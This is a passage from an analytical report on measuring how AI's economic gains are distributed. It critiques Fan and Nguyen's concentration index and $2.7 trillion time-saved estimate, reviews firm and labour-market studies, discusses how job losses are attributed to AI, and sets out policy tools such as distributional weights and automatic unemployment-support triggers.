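For each occupation, *g* is its share of the time saved, *e* is its share of workers, and *R* is the position of its middle worker in the wage ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The scaling factor *μ* is the sum of *g* × *e*. The result is 0 if the time saved doesn't favour either end of the ranking, and it approaches 1 if all of it goes to a tiny group at the top. The result is 0.49 for the United States and 0.98 for Tanzania.

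The formula gives large occupations too much weight because it multiplies by their share of workers even though *g* already reflects their size. The standard index from health economics, which Fan and Nguyen adapted, would use time saved per worker in place of *g*. Applied to the table, it gives 0.44.

Comparing countries raises a bigger problem. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the gains are spread relatively broadly in the United States, while almost all of them go to the top in Tanzania. Much of that gap reflects the share of workers who are professionals in each country, rather than how widely people there use AI. If American professionals received all of the time saved, the US index would still be only 0.53, because professionals are nearly a quarter of US workers and managers rank above them. In a country where the best-paid 4% of workers received everything, the index would be 0.96.

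Anthropic's privacy rule probably widens the gap. In the February sample, 29% of conversations from countries with a task breakdown had no country-level task label, mostly because too few people in the country had raised the task. In a country with few users, only the most popular tasks remain visible, and these are often software tasks. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow over time, every visible conversation fell into a single group of occupations.

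The most hopeful result is that the concentration index fell in 43 of those 81 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 23 in the previous three months. Fan and Nguyen warn against reading too much into this. Claude's users have historically included more software engineers than its competitors' users, so the fall may partly be due to Anthropic attracting a wider range of customers. They also find that the index fell faster in countries where English is an official language, but the difference is at most 0.006 every three months.

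### From time saved to $2.7 trillion

Fan and Nguyen also put a money value on the time. Their worked example uses the task "modify existing software":

1. Claude estimates that the task takes a person 3.54 hours alone and 0.30 hours with AI, which saves 3.24 hours.
2. The task accounts for 4.276% of Claude conversations. If people have 800 million conversations a week with all AI services, about 34.2 million of them concern this task, and they save 110.8 million hours.
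3. At the US wage for computing work, $50.89 an hour, that time is worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

The full estimate repeats this for every task, using each country's own wages. The total for 86 countries is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. The share is 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, compared with about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. China is missing because Anthropic does not operate there.

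The figure of 800 million conversations a week is a rough guess. Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly users of Claude's website. They assume that half of these people use it on any given day and have three conversations each, which makes about 200 million a week. They also assume that Claude has a quarter of the market for professional use, which brings the total to 800 million. If Claude instead has 150 million conversations a week and a 35% share, the estimated annual value is $1.6 trillion. With 250 million and a 15% share, it is $6.1 trillion.

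That range goes with the middle scenario in the same table, which is $2.9 trillion. The value is proportional to the number of conversations, so the equivalent range around $2.7 trillion is about $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion.

The estimate's growth is even less certain than its level. The value rose from $1.5 trillion in November 2025 to $2.7 trillion in February 2026, and about 84% of the increase came from a larger number of conversations. Fan and Nguyen inferred that number from visits to Claude's website. If Claude was taking users from its competitors in those months, total AI use grew more slowly than Fan and Nguyen assume.

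The time savings are also Claude's own estimates. Fan and Nguyen recalculated the total using the low and high ends of each estimate's margin of error, and it stayed between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. This check accounts for random error but would not reveal whether Claude consistently overestimates how long people take without help.

The method also prices personal use as if it were paid work. In spring 2026, about 35% of weekday Claude chats and almost half of weekend chats were personal. Yet the classifier found an occupational task in all but about 4% of the conversations in Fan and Nguyen's February data. Helping a student with an essay, for example, can count as time saved for a teacher.

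Under these assumptions, an average conversation saves about $65 of labour, and an average user saves almost $3,000 a month. In the GDP-B survey of March 2026, American users valued AI at an average of $124.50 a month. The two figures measure different things, since an employer may receive most of the value of time saved at work, and the survey capped its offers at $500. Even so, a gap this large suggests that people would not have spent many of the hours counted as saved, because without AI they would have done the task less thoroughly or skipped it.

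If pay is about half of GDP, a saving of 4.2% of GDP in rich countries equals about 8% of workers' total pay there. Businesses also report much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, similarly found that most US firms used AI lightly or not at all.

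Some of the errors make the estimate too low. It leaves out businesses that connect their own software to Claude, a use that Fan and Nguyen roughly calculate to be worth $1.14 trillion a year. They describe the $2.7 trillion figure as indicative and do not present it as an addition to GDP, so a headline saying that AI already adds 3.4% to the economy would misreport their result.

### What happens when people get the tools

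Experiments and company records can show what changes after people start using AI. The best-known example is a study by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. The agents' employer gave them an AI assistant trained on past conversations, including those of its best agents, that suggested what to ask and how to explain the answer. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) reports that productivity rose by 15% on average and by around 30% among less skilled and experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience did about as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it.

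Leigh also describes an experiment in which nearly 1,200 adults worked on a business problem, some of them with AI. The performance gap between more and less educated people was about three-quarters smaller among those who had AI.

These results and the concentration index can both be right, because AI can help the weakest agents most within a call centre while most use across the economy is in occupations that pay far more than call centres do. Imas adds in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that controlled studies usually tell everyone to use AI and often train them to do it. Outside a study, people and firms choose whether to use it, and Yotzov and colleagues find that younger and more productive firms are more likely to do so.

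Gains from AI can differ as much between firms as between workers. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI tools into the software its sellers use to run their shops. The tools write product listings, make images and videos, track competitors and help with customer service. After a free month they cost 99 yuan (about $14) a month, so a shop with five employees can afford the same tools as a big one.

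The platform's records from October 2023 to July 2025 show which shops used the tools, what they used them for, and how much they sold. Barwick and colleagues matched shops that adopted AI with similar shops that did not, then compared how their sales changed. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% for shops with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). Most of this increase came from a 47.0% rise in orders. The smallest shops gained most in proportion to their size.

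Barwick and colleagues find that the market grew, so adopters' gains did not come only from taking other shops' customers. In product categories where buyers and sellers had previously struggled to get good information about each other, existing shops sold more, new shops opened, and more new products appeared.

The true effect may be smaller, because shops chose whether to adopt AI and some owners may have signed up just as they were about to expand. Barwick and colleagues address this with a second statistical method, which supports their results. But *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan also co-wrote, reports randomised experiments in online retail in which the effects on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3%. The platform's newer tools cover more of a shop's work, which might explain part of the difference.

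American data show smaller gains. The JPMorganChase Institute, the bank's research arm, studied the accounts of about 124,000 small businesses. Those that paid for AI month after month took in about $47,000 more in their first year than those that only tried it, roughly 4% of their usual revenue (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*). Firms at least eight years old had no statistically significant gain. This comparison is weaker than the Chinese one, because businesses that keep paying for AI are likely to be the ones it helped.

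### Who keeps the gain

Suppose a support agent earns $20 an hour and solves two problems in that time, so each one costs the employer $10 in wages. With AI, the agent solves 30% more, and the wage cost drops to $7.69. That $2.31 could go to any of four groups:

- the agent, if pay rises with output
- the employer, if pay and prices stay the same
- customers, if competition forces the employer to cut prices
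- the AI company, if it can charge almost $2.31 per problem

The usage records would be identical in all four cases, and also if the employer cut agents' hours by 23% while the number of problems stayed the same.

Leigh expects owners to do best, partly because most businesses rent their AI from a few companies that may be able to charge a toll across the economy. Pay could become more equal among workers while total income becomes less equal.

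The business studies show only part of where the money went. Of the extra $47,000 that American firms took in, about $31,000 went on higher expenses, and a growing share of their card spending went to software and digital marketing. Profit margins barely changed. The Chinese shops used less staff time per order but had 47% more orders, so their total need for staff would fall only if the time per order dropped by more than about 32%. Higher sales alone do not show what happened to wages.

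AI also affects people who never use it and so wouldn't appear in any AI company's records. A shopper may get a better product from one of the Chinese sellers. Someone else may pay more for a laptop, since Carollo and colleagues report that the data-centre boom has pushed up the price of memory chips.

Records of AI use also leave out applicants who aren't hired. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that the company's employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Over the same period, junior technical jobs became a smaller share of its hiring. This is one unusual company, but it shows how a novice who already has a job could gain from AI while another is never hired.

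Outsiders have had little opportunity to fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI labs hold most of the data and that their published analyses often answer the labs' own questions. Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's usage data, but collected the data for them.

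## Can a change in living standards be traced to AI?

AI's effect on living standards is the difference between how people live with AI and how they would have lived without it. Statisticians can record only how people actually live. Suppose the median household's disposable income rises from $40,000 to $41,000 over four years. AI has left that household $1,000 a year worse off if its income would otherwise have risen to $42,000, but $1,500 a year better off if it would otherwise have fallen to $39,500.

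To trace a change in living standards to AI, researchers have to estimate what living standards would have been without it, either from people and firms that AI affected less or from a model of the economy. A better measure of welfare doesn't remove the need for this estimate.

### What else changed after 2022

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation. Higher rates, or other changes in those years, could also explain why some workers did badly.

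| Change | Why its effects can look like AI's |
|---|---|
| Inflation | Prices rose faster than pay in many occupations |
| Higher interest rates | Technology companies lost cheap funding and hired less |
| US tax rules | From 2022 to 2025, companies had to spread their deductions for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive |
| The end of the pandemic hiring boom | Employers cut office staff they had taken on in 2020 and 2021 |
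| Working from home | Beginners are harder to train and supervise at a distance |
| Tariffs and immigration policy | Occupations differ in how much they depend on trade and on immigrant workers |

Inflation alone lowered living standards considerably in 2022. *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) cites International Labour Organization figures showing that real wages in the richer G20 countries fell by 2.8% that year, the sharpest drop since the series began. ChatGPT existed for only the last month of the year, so it is unlikely to have caused the drop.

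Inflation affects everyone, so researchers can remove much of its effect by comparing one group of workers with another. This comparison can't separate AI's effect from that of another cause that affects the same occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists pandemic hiring, remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrants as possible causes of this kind.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

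The simplest way to attribute a job loss is to ask the employer. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give, and has tracked AI as a separate reason since May 2023. The figures up to 2025 come from Kandasamy, and the latest come from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| Year | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
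|---|---|---|
| 2023, from May | 4,247 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| 2026, to November | 142,393 | 21% |

A company has an incentive to blame AI for layoffs, because this makes it look modern to investors, while admitting that it hired too many people makes it look badly run. The news site The Insider attributes many "AI-related" layoffs to pandemic over-hiring, inflation and pressure from investors.

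The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI changes far more from month to month than the technology does. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's share of cuts also rose in 2026 partly because other cuts fell. According to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), total cuts through November were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, and a 92% drop in government cuts explains more than half of that decline.

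The count could also be too low. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that layoff announcements miss hiring freezes, jobs that employers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do the work. Those workers lost their jobs because of AI too, but a study of which tasks AI can perform would miss them.

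### Comparing more and less exposed work

Most researchers ignore employers' reasons and use exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. They check whether employment or pay changed differently in highly exposed occupations than in others after AI arrived.

Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations measures the difference between them, which can be very different from AI's effect on the whole economy. Suppose each group employs 100 people, and AI pushes five people out of the exposed group into the unexposed one. Employment is now 95 and 105, a gap of 10 points, even though nobody is out of work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement*, note that such moves can enlarge the measured decline.

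Data centres also widen the gap between the exposed and comparison groups. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. Exposure scores usually rank construction low, so these AI-created jobs would raise employment in the comparison group and make the exposed group look worse. Comparing the groups also misses any effect AI has on both equally, such as lower prices.

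The results also depend heavily on the exposure score. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) calculates scores from several sources of usage data, including consumer chats with Claude, business use of Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. All the estimated effects on employment were negative, but the largest was 22 times the smallest. The estimated effects on labour force participation were positive with some scores and negative with others.

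Exposure scores can still serve as an early warning. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) matches them to new claims for unemployment benefits and publishes the results almost in real time. The paper describes the scores as an indirect proxy for actual AI use. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim benefits, so the tracker would miss one of the groups people worry about most.

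### How exposed US sectors divided their gains

Most exposure studies look at jobs or pay. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, also estimate output, so they can ask how much of the extra output went to workers.

Makridis and Johnston use administrative records that cover nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024. They score each industry in each state on its exposure to AI, based on the occupations it employed before the pandemic. In an article about the research, they give the example of the oil industry, which employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers in Texas than in Oklahoma. They compare how such sectors developed, after removing the effects of anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year. A rise in interest rates that hurt oil companies equally everywhere would therefore not affect the result.

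The estimates are for a difference in exposure of one standard deviation, roughly the distance between an average sector and a clearly more exposed one. By 2024, the more exposed sector had:

- 10% more output
- 3.9% more jobs
- 4.8% higher total pay

Suppose a sector produces $100 and pays $60 in wages, the share that Makridis and Johnston assume. Output rises to $110 and total pay to $62.90, so workers receive $2.90 of the extra $10, or 29 cents of each extra dollar. The other 71 cents goes to capital. Makridis and Johnston describe this amount as profits, though it can also include the cost of replacing equipment.

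Labour's share falls by about 2.8 percentage points in this calculation, from 60% to 57.2%. Makridis and Johnston report a fall of five points, apparently because they subtracted one growth rate from the other.

Most of the extra pay comes from new jobs, since pay per worker rises by only about 0.9%. If the new employees came from jobs in less exposed sectors, workers as a whole gained less than 29 cents.

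The gains also depended on the type of work. Employment rose by about 4% where AI needs a human collaborator but didn't change significantly where AI can work independently, and total pay there fell slightly. In separate survey data, hourly wages rose by 1.4% for college graduates and 0.46% for everyone else. The job gains were concentrated in states where people changed jobs often before AI arrived, and were close to zero in states where they didn't.

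The 29-cent figure is uncertain because it relies on a 10% effect on output, while the paper's abstract puts the effect at 7%. If total pay still rose by 4.8%, workers would receive 41 cents of each extra dollar.

A bigger problem is that the effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston credit early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, but in 2021 Copilot was open only to a limited group of testers. Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation, because many of the office jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. A sector with many such jobs might have recovered faster from the pandemic for that reason alone, and the controls for state and industry wouldn't remove the difference.

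The size of the effect is also hard to explain. According to surveys that Meng and Chen cite, AI saved US workers only 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. Time savings alone could hardly make one sector's output 10% higher than another's by 2024, though new firms and products might also raise output.

*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a follow-up by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, uses workers' reports of how often they use AI and finds that output grew faster after 2020 where use was higher. The pattern did not appear when they measured use by industry only, with a Census Bureau survey of businesses, and they call their estimates "descriptive rather than causal". Makridis reports on the news site interest.co.nz that each additional percentage point in the share of frequent users is associated with 0.1% to 0.2% more output and 0.2% to 0.4% more jobs. Taken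 literally, these figures imply lower output per worker where people use AI more, the opposite of the earlier result.

Johnston and Makridis provide reasonable evidence that exposed US sectors had not suffered large net job losses by 2024. Their evidence on how AI's gains were divided is much weaker, because it holds only if AI caused the whole difference in output.

### Studies that find little effect

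Denmark has unusually good data for this question. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) link large surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on earnings or recorded hours for individual workers or whole workplaces, and their estimates are precise.

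Makridis and Johnston reply that the Danish study compares similar workers who do and don't use chatbots, so it would miss growth across a whole sector. They add that collective agreements cover about 82% of workers in Denmark and about 12% in the United States, which makes Danish pay slower to adjust. That could explain the result for earnings, but it is a less convincing explanation of the result for hours.

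The Danish data also bear on the dispute over whether AI has reduced employment among young workers. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark, but Leigh reports that the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall. If AI were the main cause, the losses should be concentrated in those firms, unless other firms were hiring less because they expected to adopt AI later.

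Meng and Chen report that one US study of payroll records finds a 19% employment gap for 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The gap shrinks when researchers account for education, and part of it predates generative AI. A study by Tucker finds a 12.4% decline among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

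A relative decline in young people's employment doesn't have to mean that they lost jobs. It would also appear if their employment in exposed occupations stayed the same while that of their older colleagues rose by 10%. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about its own main finding.

Studies that find no effect may be too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen calculate how much employment would have fallen if every hour that AI saved had turned into lost employment. Workers save about 36 minutes for each 100 minutes they spend using AI, so the benchmark for this worst case is 0.36. Meng and Chen also recalculate a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and find that the data are compatible with any loss up to 0.39. A second comparison is compatible with losses up to 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35. Neither result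 rules out the worst case. But because AI saves so few hours overall, even the worst case would have reduced employment by only around 2% so far.

### Following adoption firm by firm

When an employer gives AI to some teams months before others, the teams still waiting make a good comparison group. Both groups face the same inflation, interest rates and tariffs, so a difference that appears when the first teams get the tool is probably due to the tool. The study of customer-support agents described earlier made this comparison, so its productivity gain is much easier to attribute to AI than a change in national income is.

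Studying individual companies makes AI's effect easier to isolate but covers little of the economy. A study of one company can't include what its competitors' staff lost or what its customers saved. Firms also choose when to adopt AI, which can distort comparisons between them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) account for firms' choice to adopt AI by using the universities from which each firm had historically hired. These hiring links affect how easily a firm can adopt AI but should have little other influence on its recent job numbers. They find that AI replaced a good deal of work in individual tasks, but overall employment changed only modestly because firms that adopted AI became more productive and needed more labour. A study of the exposed tasks alone would have found the loss but missed the growth that offset it.

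### Simulating an economy with and without AI

Economists can run a model of the whole economy twice, once with fast automation and once without, and compare the results. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) does this with a model of 17 world regions and three skill groups. It assumes that automation reduces labour's share of US income ten times as fast as it otherwise would, raising capital's share from about 34% to 60% by 2060.

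In the main scenario simulated by Benzell and Ye, everyone born in the United States in 2020 benefits. The low-skilled, defined as the bottom 76% of earners, are 49% better off than they would have been, and the top 4% are 70% better off. Benzell and Ye then add the assumption that the new technology also favours highly skilled workers. With this change, the low-skilled group's share of national income falls from 22% to 4%, and every low-skilled person born before 2060 is worse off. Whether the simulated automation boom helps or harms most Americans therefore depends on that assumption.

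How a model represents AI also matters. This one treats AI as expensive equipment that pays off only where labour is costly, so China cannot adopt the most advanced technology until 2046. But the small Chinese online shops described in the previous section were renting AI tools for about $14 a month by 2025.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows in two formulas how much depends on which workers AI can replace:

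total pay of replaceable workers = *Y* × (*s* − *a* × *c*)

total pay of complementary workers = *Y* × (*t* + *a* × *c*)

Here *Y* is output, *s* and *t* are the two groups' shares of output before AI, *a* is spending on AI as a share of output, and *c* is the part of that spending that goes to complementary workers, whose skills AI makes more useful. Suppose replaceable workers start with 40% of output and complementary workers with 30%. If spending on AI reaches 20% of output and half of it goes to complementary workers, the shares become 30% and 40%. Replaceable workers then earn more than before only if AI raises output by more than a third. Before running the model, someone has to assume whether a particular lawyer or programmer is replaceable.

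### When policy needs to know the cause

A fund that compensated people for losing work to AI would need to decide case by case who qualified. The United States did this for trade under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme that stopped taking new cases in 2022. Officials had to decide whether foreign trade had contributed to a layoff. This would be harder for AI, because there is no equivalent of customs records for its use. Employers would influence the outcome by choosing what reason to give for a layoff, and a graduate whom nobody hired would have no layoff to investigate. If the Danish findings hold elsewhere, a fund that paid only people from firms that used AI would also miss many of the young workers who had fallen behind.

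Charging each AI company for the harm it causes requires tracing that harm to the company. Estimates of employment effects differ by a factor of 22, so a company could contest almost any bill. A general tax on profits avoids this problem because the tax authority needs to know only how much profit the company made.

Income support for anyone who loses out doesn't require tracing the loss to AI either. A family that can't pay its rent needs the same help whether the cause was AI, a tariff or high interest rates. In their main automation scenario, Benzell and Ye test a payment of $5,000 a year to every adult. The payment makes the bottom 76% better off whether the government funds it with a progressive income tax or a tax on consumption, and lowers US output by 2% to 3% by 2050. If one country alone funded it with a tax on corporate profits, businesses would leave and every group would be worse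 off. The drawback of paying everyone is that much of the money goes to people who have gained from AI or were never affected by it.

A government could start giving support whenever an index such as Kandasamy's fell, although Kandasamy accepts that the index does not show that AI caused the fall. But the government would need to know the cause to choose a lasting remedy. If high interest rates are keeping graduates out of work, their prospects should improve when rates fall. If AI is doing the work they used to start on, lower rates may do little for them, and employers might need an incentive to train beginners again.

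## How could governments tie AI policy to these measures?

Governments can publish a measure of who benefits from AI, use it to appraise policies before adopting them, use it to trigger payments automatically, or make permission to develop or deploy AI depend on it. Errors matter more as decisions depend more on the measure. A wrong figure that would mislead readers of a report could, in a rule for AI companies, block useful technology or let a harmful change go ahead.

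### Does publishing a measure change anything?

Under most proposals so far, including the UN's dashboard of 31 indicators, governments would only publish the results. New Zealand went further in its 2019 "wellbeing budget", asking ministers who wanted new money to show how it would serve one of five priorities. Mental health, one of these, received NZ$1.9 billion. But an official inquiry had recommended a large expansion of mental health services a few months earlier, so the government might have provided the money anyway.

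A 2020 New Zealand law required the government to state its wellbeing objectives with each budget and the Treasury to report on wellbeing at least every four years. It did not require anyone to act on the objectives or the reports, and the government that took office in 2023 dropped the "wellbeing budget" label.

New Zealand's Child Poverty Reduction Act of 2018 lists the measures of child poverty, requires governments to set targets for them, and has the national statistician report the results every year. New Zealand has missed some of its targets, but the annual reports make those misses public. This is only one country, but it suggests that a published measure has more influence when a law specifies the indicator, requires a target and names who reports on it.

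### Weighing gains and losses before adopting a policy

When officials appraise a policy, they estimate its costs and benefits and usually count a pound the same whoever gains or loses it. Distributional weights change that. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), which guides appraisal across the UK government, gives this formula for the weight of a group:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

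Officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households, then multiply each group's gain or loss by its weight. The exponent in the weight plays the same role as inequality aversion in Atkinson's measure. With an exponent of 1.3, a pound for a group with half the national median income counts 2.46 times as much as a pound for a group at the median.

Suppose a department wants to replace a telephone advice line with an AI service. Better-off users save time and get better answers, but many poorer users struggle with the service and miss payments they are entitled to. The national median income is £36,000.

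| | Better-off users | Poorer users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | £54,000 | £18,000 | |
| Gain or loss per year | +£100m | −£40m | +£60m |
| Weight | 0.59 | 2.46 | |
| Weighted gain or loss | +£59.0m | −£98.5m | −£39.5m |

The department would adopt the service if it didn't apply weights, but reject it if it did. HM Treasury asks officials to calculate "switching values", the values of key assumptions at which a choice changes. Here the switching value of the exponent is about 0.83. Okun's answer to the leaky bucket implied an exponent of 0.43, which is below the switching value, so he would have approved the service.

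Many economists would object that the department should adopt the service and compensate the losers. If better-off users paid £40 million to poorer users, nobody would lose and £60 million would be left, minus the cost of the transfer. That is better than rejecting the service, but only if the government actually makes the transfer.

UK officials do not decide on the weighted figures alone. They must also show the unweighted figures, and HM Treasury tells them not to reject a proposal only because its ratio of benefits to costs is below some level. The exponent may also change. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 1.25 and put the plausible range at 1 to 1.5, though the advice-line proposal fails anywhere in that range.

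The United States briefly had a similar formula. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing federal regulations, and recommended weights with an exponent of 1.4. Agencies decided when to use weights and could treat the weighted result as their main estimate, but still had to publish the unweighted one (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The Trump administration rescinded it in early 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, which has no such formula. Equitable Growth (2025) argues that many federal agencies could calculate weights anyway.

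Even where the guidance allows weights, officials seldom apply them. The Department for Transport's *Distribution Incidence Research* (2026), a study by the consultancy Systra and the University of Leeds, found the case for weights persuasive but noted that they are "rarely used in official policy work worldwide". One reason is that benefits can pass to other people, as when a faster train line pushes up rents and landlords end up with the passengers' gain. The researchers tried to estimate how much of the benefit shifts this way but could not produce usable figures.

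The same problem would affect a subsidy for AI tools. Suppose shopkeepers with a median income of £18,000 gain £10 million from it. With the weights above, that counts as £24.6 million. If landlords with a median income of £54,000 then take half of the gain in higher rents, the total drops to £15.3 million. The AI company could also take some of the gain by raising its price.

### Safety nets that expand by themselves

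Appraisal helps when a government already has a proposal. But AI might displace workers faster than a legislature can respond, which is the argument for automatic triggers. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) proposes one. It suggests first making sure that existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, can cope with large numbers of people. Governments would then define extra cash payments, training and wage insurance (which tops up the pay of people who move to worse-paid jobs) that "expand when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds".

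The list does not specify an indicator, a level or who would choose them, and those details are most of the policy. In a US labour force of about 170 million, nearly 7 million more people would have to be out of work to reach a threshold of 10% unemployment than one of 6%. A company that expected to help pay for the support would have a reason to argue for the higher threshold. The phrase "AI-driven" also means someone must determine how much of the lost work AI caused, which a trigger based on lost work from any cause would avoid.

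OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund, a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth. A commenter under the list objects that the fund would need tax revenue from the same wages that AI is removing. This would be a serious problem for a fund that relied on income tax, but much less so for one that received shares in companies.

Such a fund wouldn't need a threshold, because its income would rise without anyone having to declare an emergency. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output rises from 100 to 132, and income that does not go to workers rises from 40 to about 73. A fund's 5% share of that non-worker income would rise from 2.0 to 3.6. This 1.6 increase is more than the 0.6 that workers lose as a group, but an equal payment to every citizen would still leave many displaced workers worse off.

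In OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It has since paid others to develop some of them. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects that share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus credits for using OpenAI's models. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027. Three of them bear directly on triggers:

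- The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two Washington think tanks, have a joint commission that will write scenarios of low, moderate and high disruption and link observable indicators to prepared policies.
- The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance", which pays out after a broad change in an occupation.
- Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will use AI agents, built from people's financial transactions, to simulate how households would respond to government payments. The team will check the simulations against people's responses to past policies.

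One advantage of livelihood insurance is that a translator would not need to prove that AI, or anything else, had caused a particular loss. But the average loss in an occupation can be a poor guide to what each member lost. Suppose the policy pays every translator when the occupation's total pay falls by 10%. If a fifth of translators lost half their pay and the rest lost nothing, four out of five recipients would not need the money. If total pay fell by only 9%, translators who had lost half their pay would get nothing. Requiring a fall in the person's own earnings as well would fix the first problem but not the second.

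### A sample trigger

The United States has used a trigger to extend unemployment benefits for decades. Under the Extended Benefits programme, unemployed people can claim for extra weeks when the share of insured workers on unemployment benefit in their state reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was high in the comparison years too. States risked losing the extra weeks while many people were still out of work, so Congress let them compare with an earlier year.

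AI could cause the same failure if it displaced workers gradually. The sample trigger below therefore compares the labour market with a fixed starting level.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of people who want work or more hours (labour underutilisation), from a monthly survey |
| Threshold | One percentage point above the average for the two years before the law passed |
| Duration | Three monthly figures in a row above the threshold |
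| Payment | 20% of a person's lost earnings for each point above the threshold, up to 60% |
| End | Three monthly figures in a row back below the threshold, and a compulsory vote in the legislature if payments last three years |

Suppose underutilisation was 8% before the law, so the threshold is 9%, and underutilisation then rises to 10.5%, which is 1.5 points above the threshold. A worker whose pay has fallen from $4,000 a month to $2,000 would receive 1.5 × 20% × $2,000 = $600 a month, whatever caused the fall. Graduates looking for a first job have no lost earnings, so they would need a flat payment instead. The law includes a vote after three years because a long-lasting rise probably calls for a different policy.

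The trigger would miss a slump in which displaced workers all found full-time jobs at much lower pay. A second test could cover that case by using fast estimates of the bottom half's disposable income, like those Blanchet, Saez and Zucman publish.

The duration rule involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose survey error lifts the monthly figure above the threshold one month in five when nothing is wrong. In a real slump, the figure is above it four months in five. If each month's error is independent, the averages are:

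| Months in a row required | Time until a false alarm | Time to detect a real slump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 1.3 months |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 13 years | 4.8 months |
| 4 | 65 years | 7.2 months |

Actual false alarms would be more common than this, because survey errors and seasonal quirks can persist for several months. They would also be fairly cheap, because payments start near zero and go only to people who have lost earnings. A trigger of two or three months is therefore probably better than one of four. An ordinary recession that set off the trigger would not be a false alarm, since the payments do not depend on why people lost earnings.

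Slow data would do more harm than a cautious duration rule. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Many inequality and health statistics are two years old. At that rate, a trigger that relied on them would start payments nearly seven doublings late (24/3.6), when AI could handle tasks about a hundred times as long as when the data were collected. The sample trigger would have a delay of about six months, including publication, and task length would roughly triple in that time.

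Task length doesn't measure job loss. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on Danish workers' earnings even after most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots. Firms may take years to use what AI can already do, which would leave time for slow statistics to register the effects, but a government can't count on that delay.

### Putting limits on automation itself

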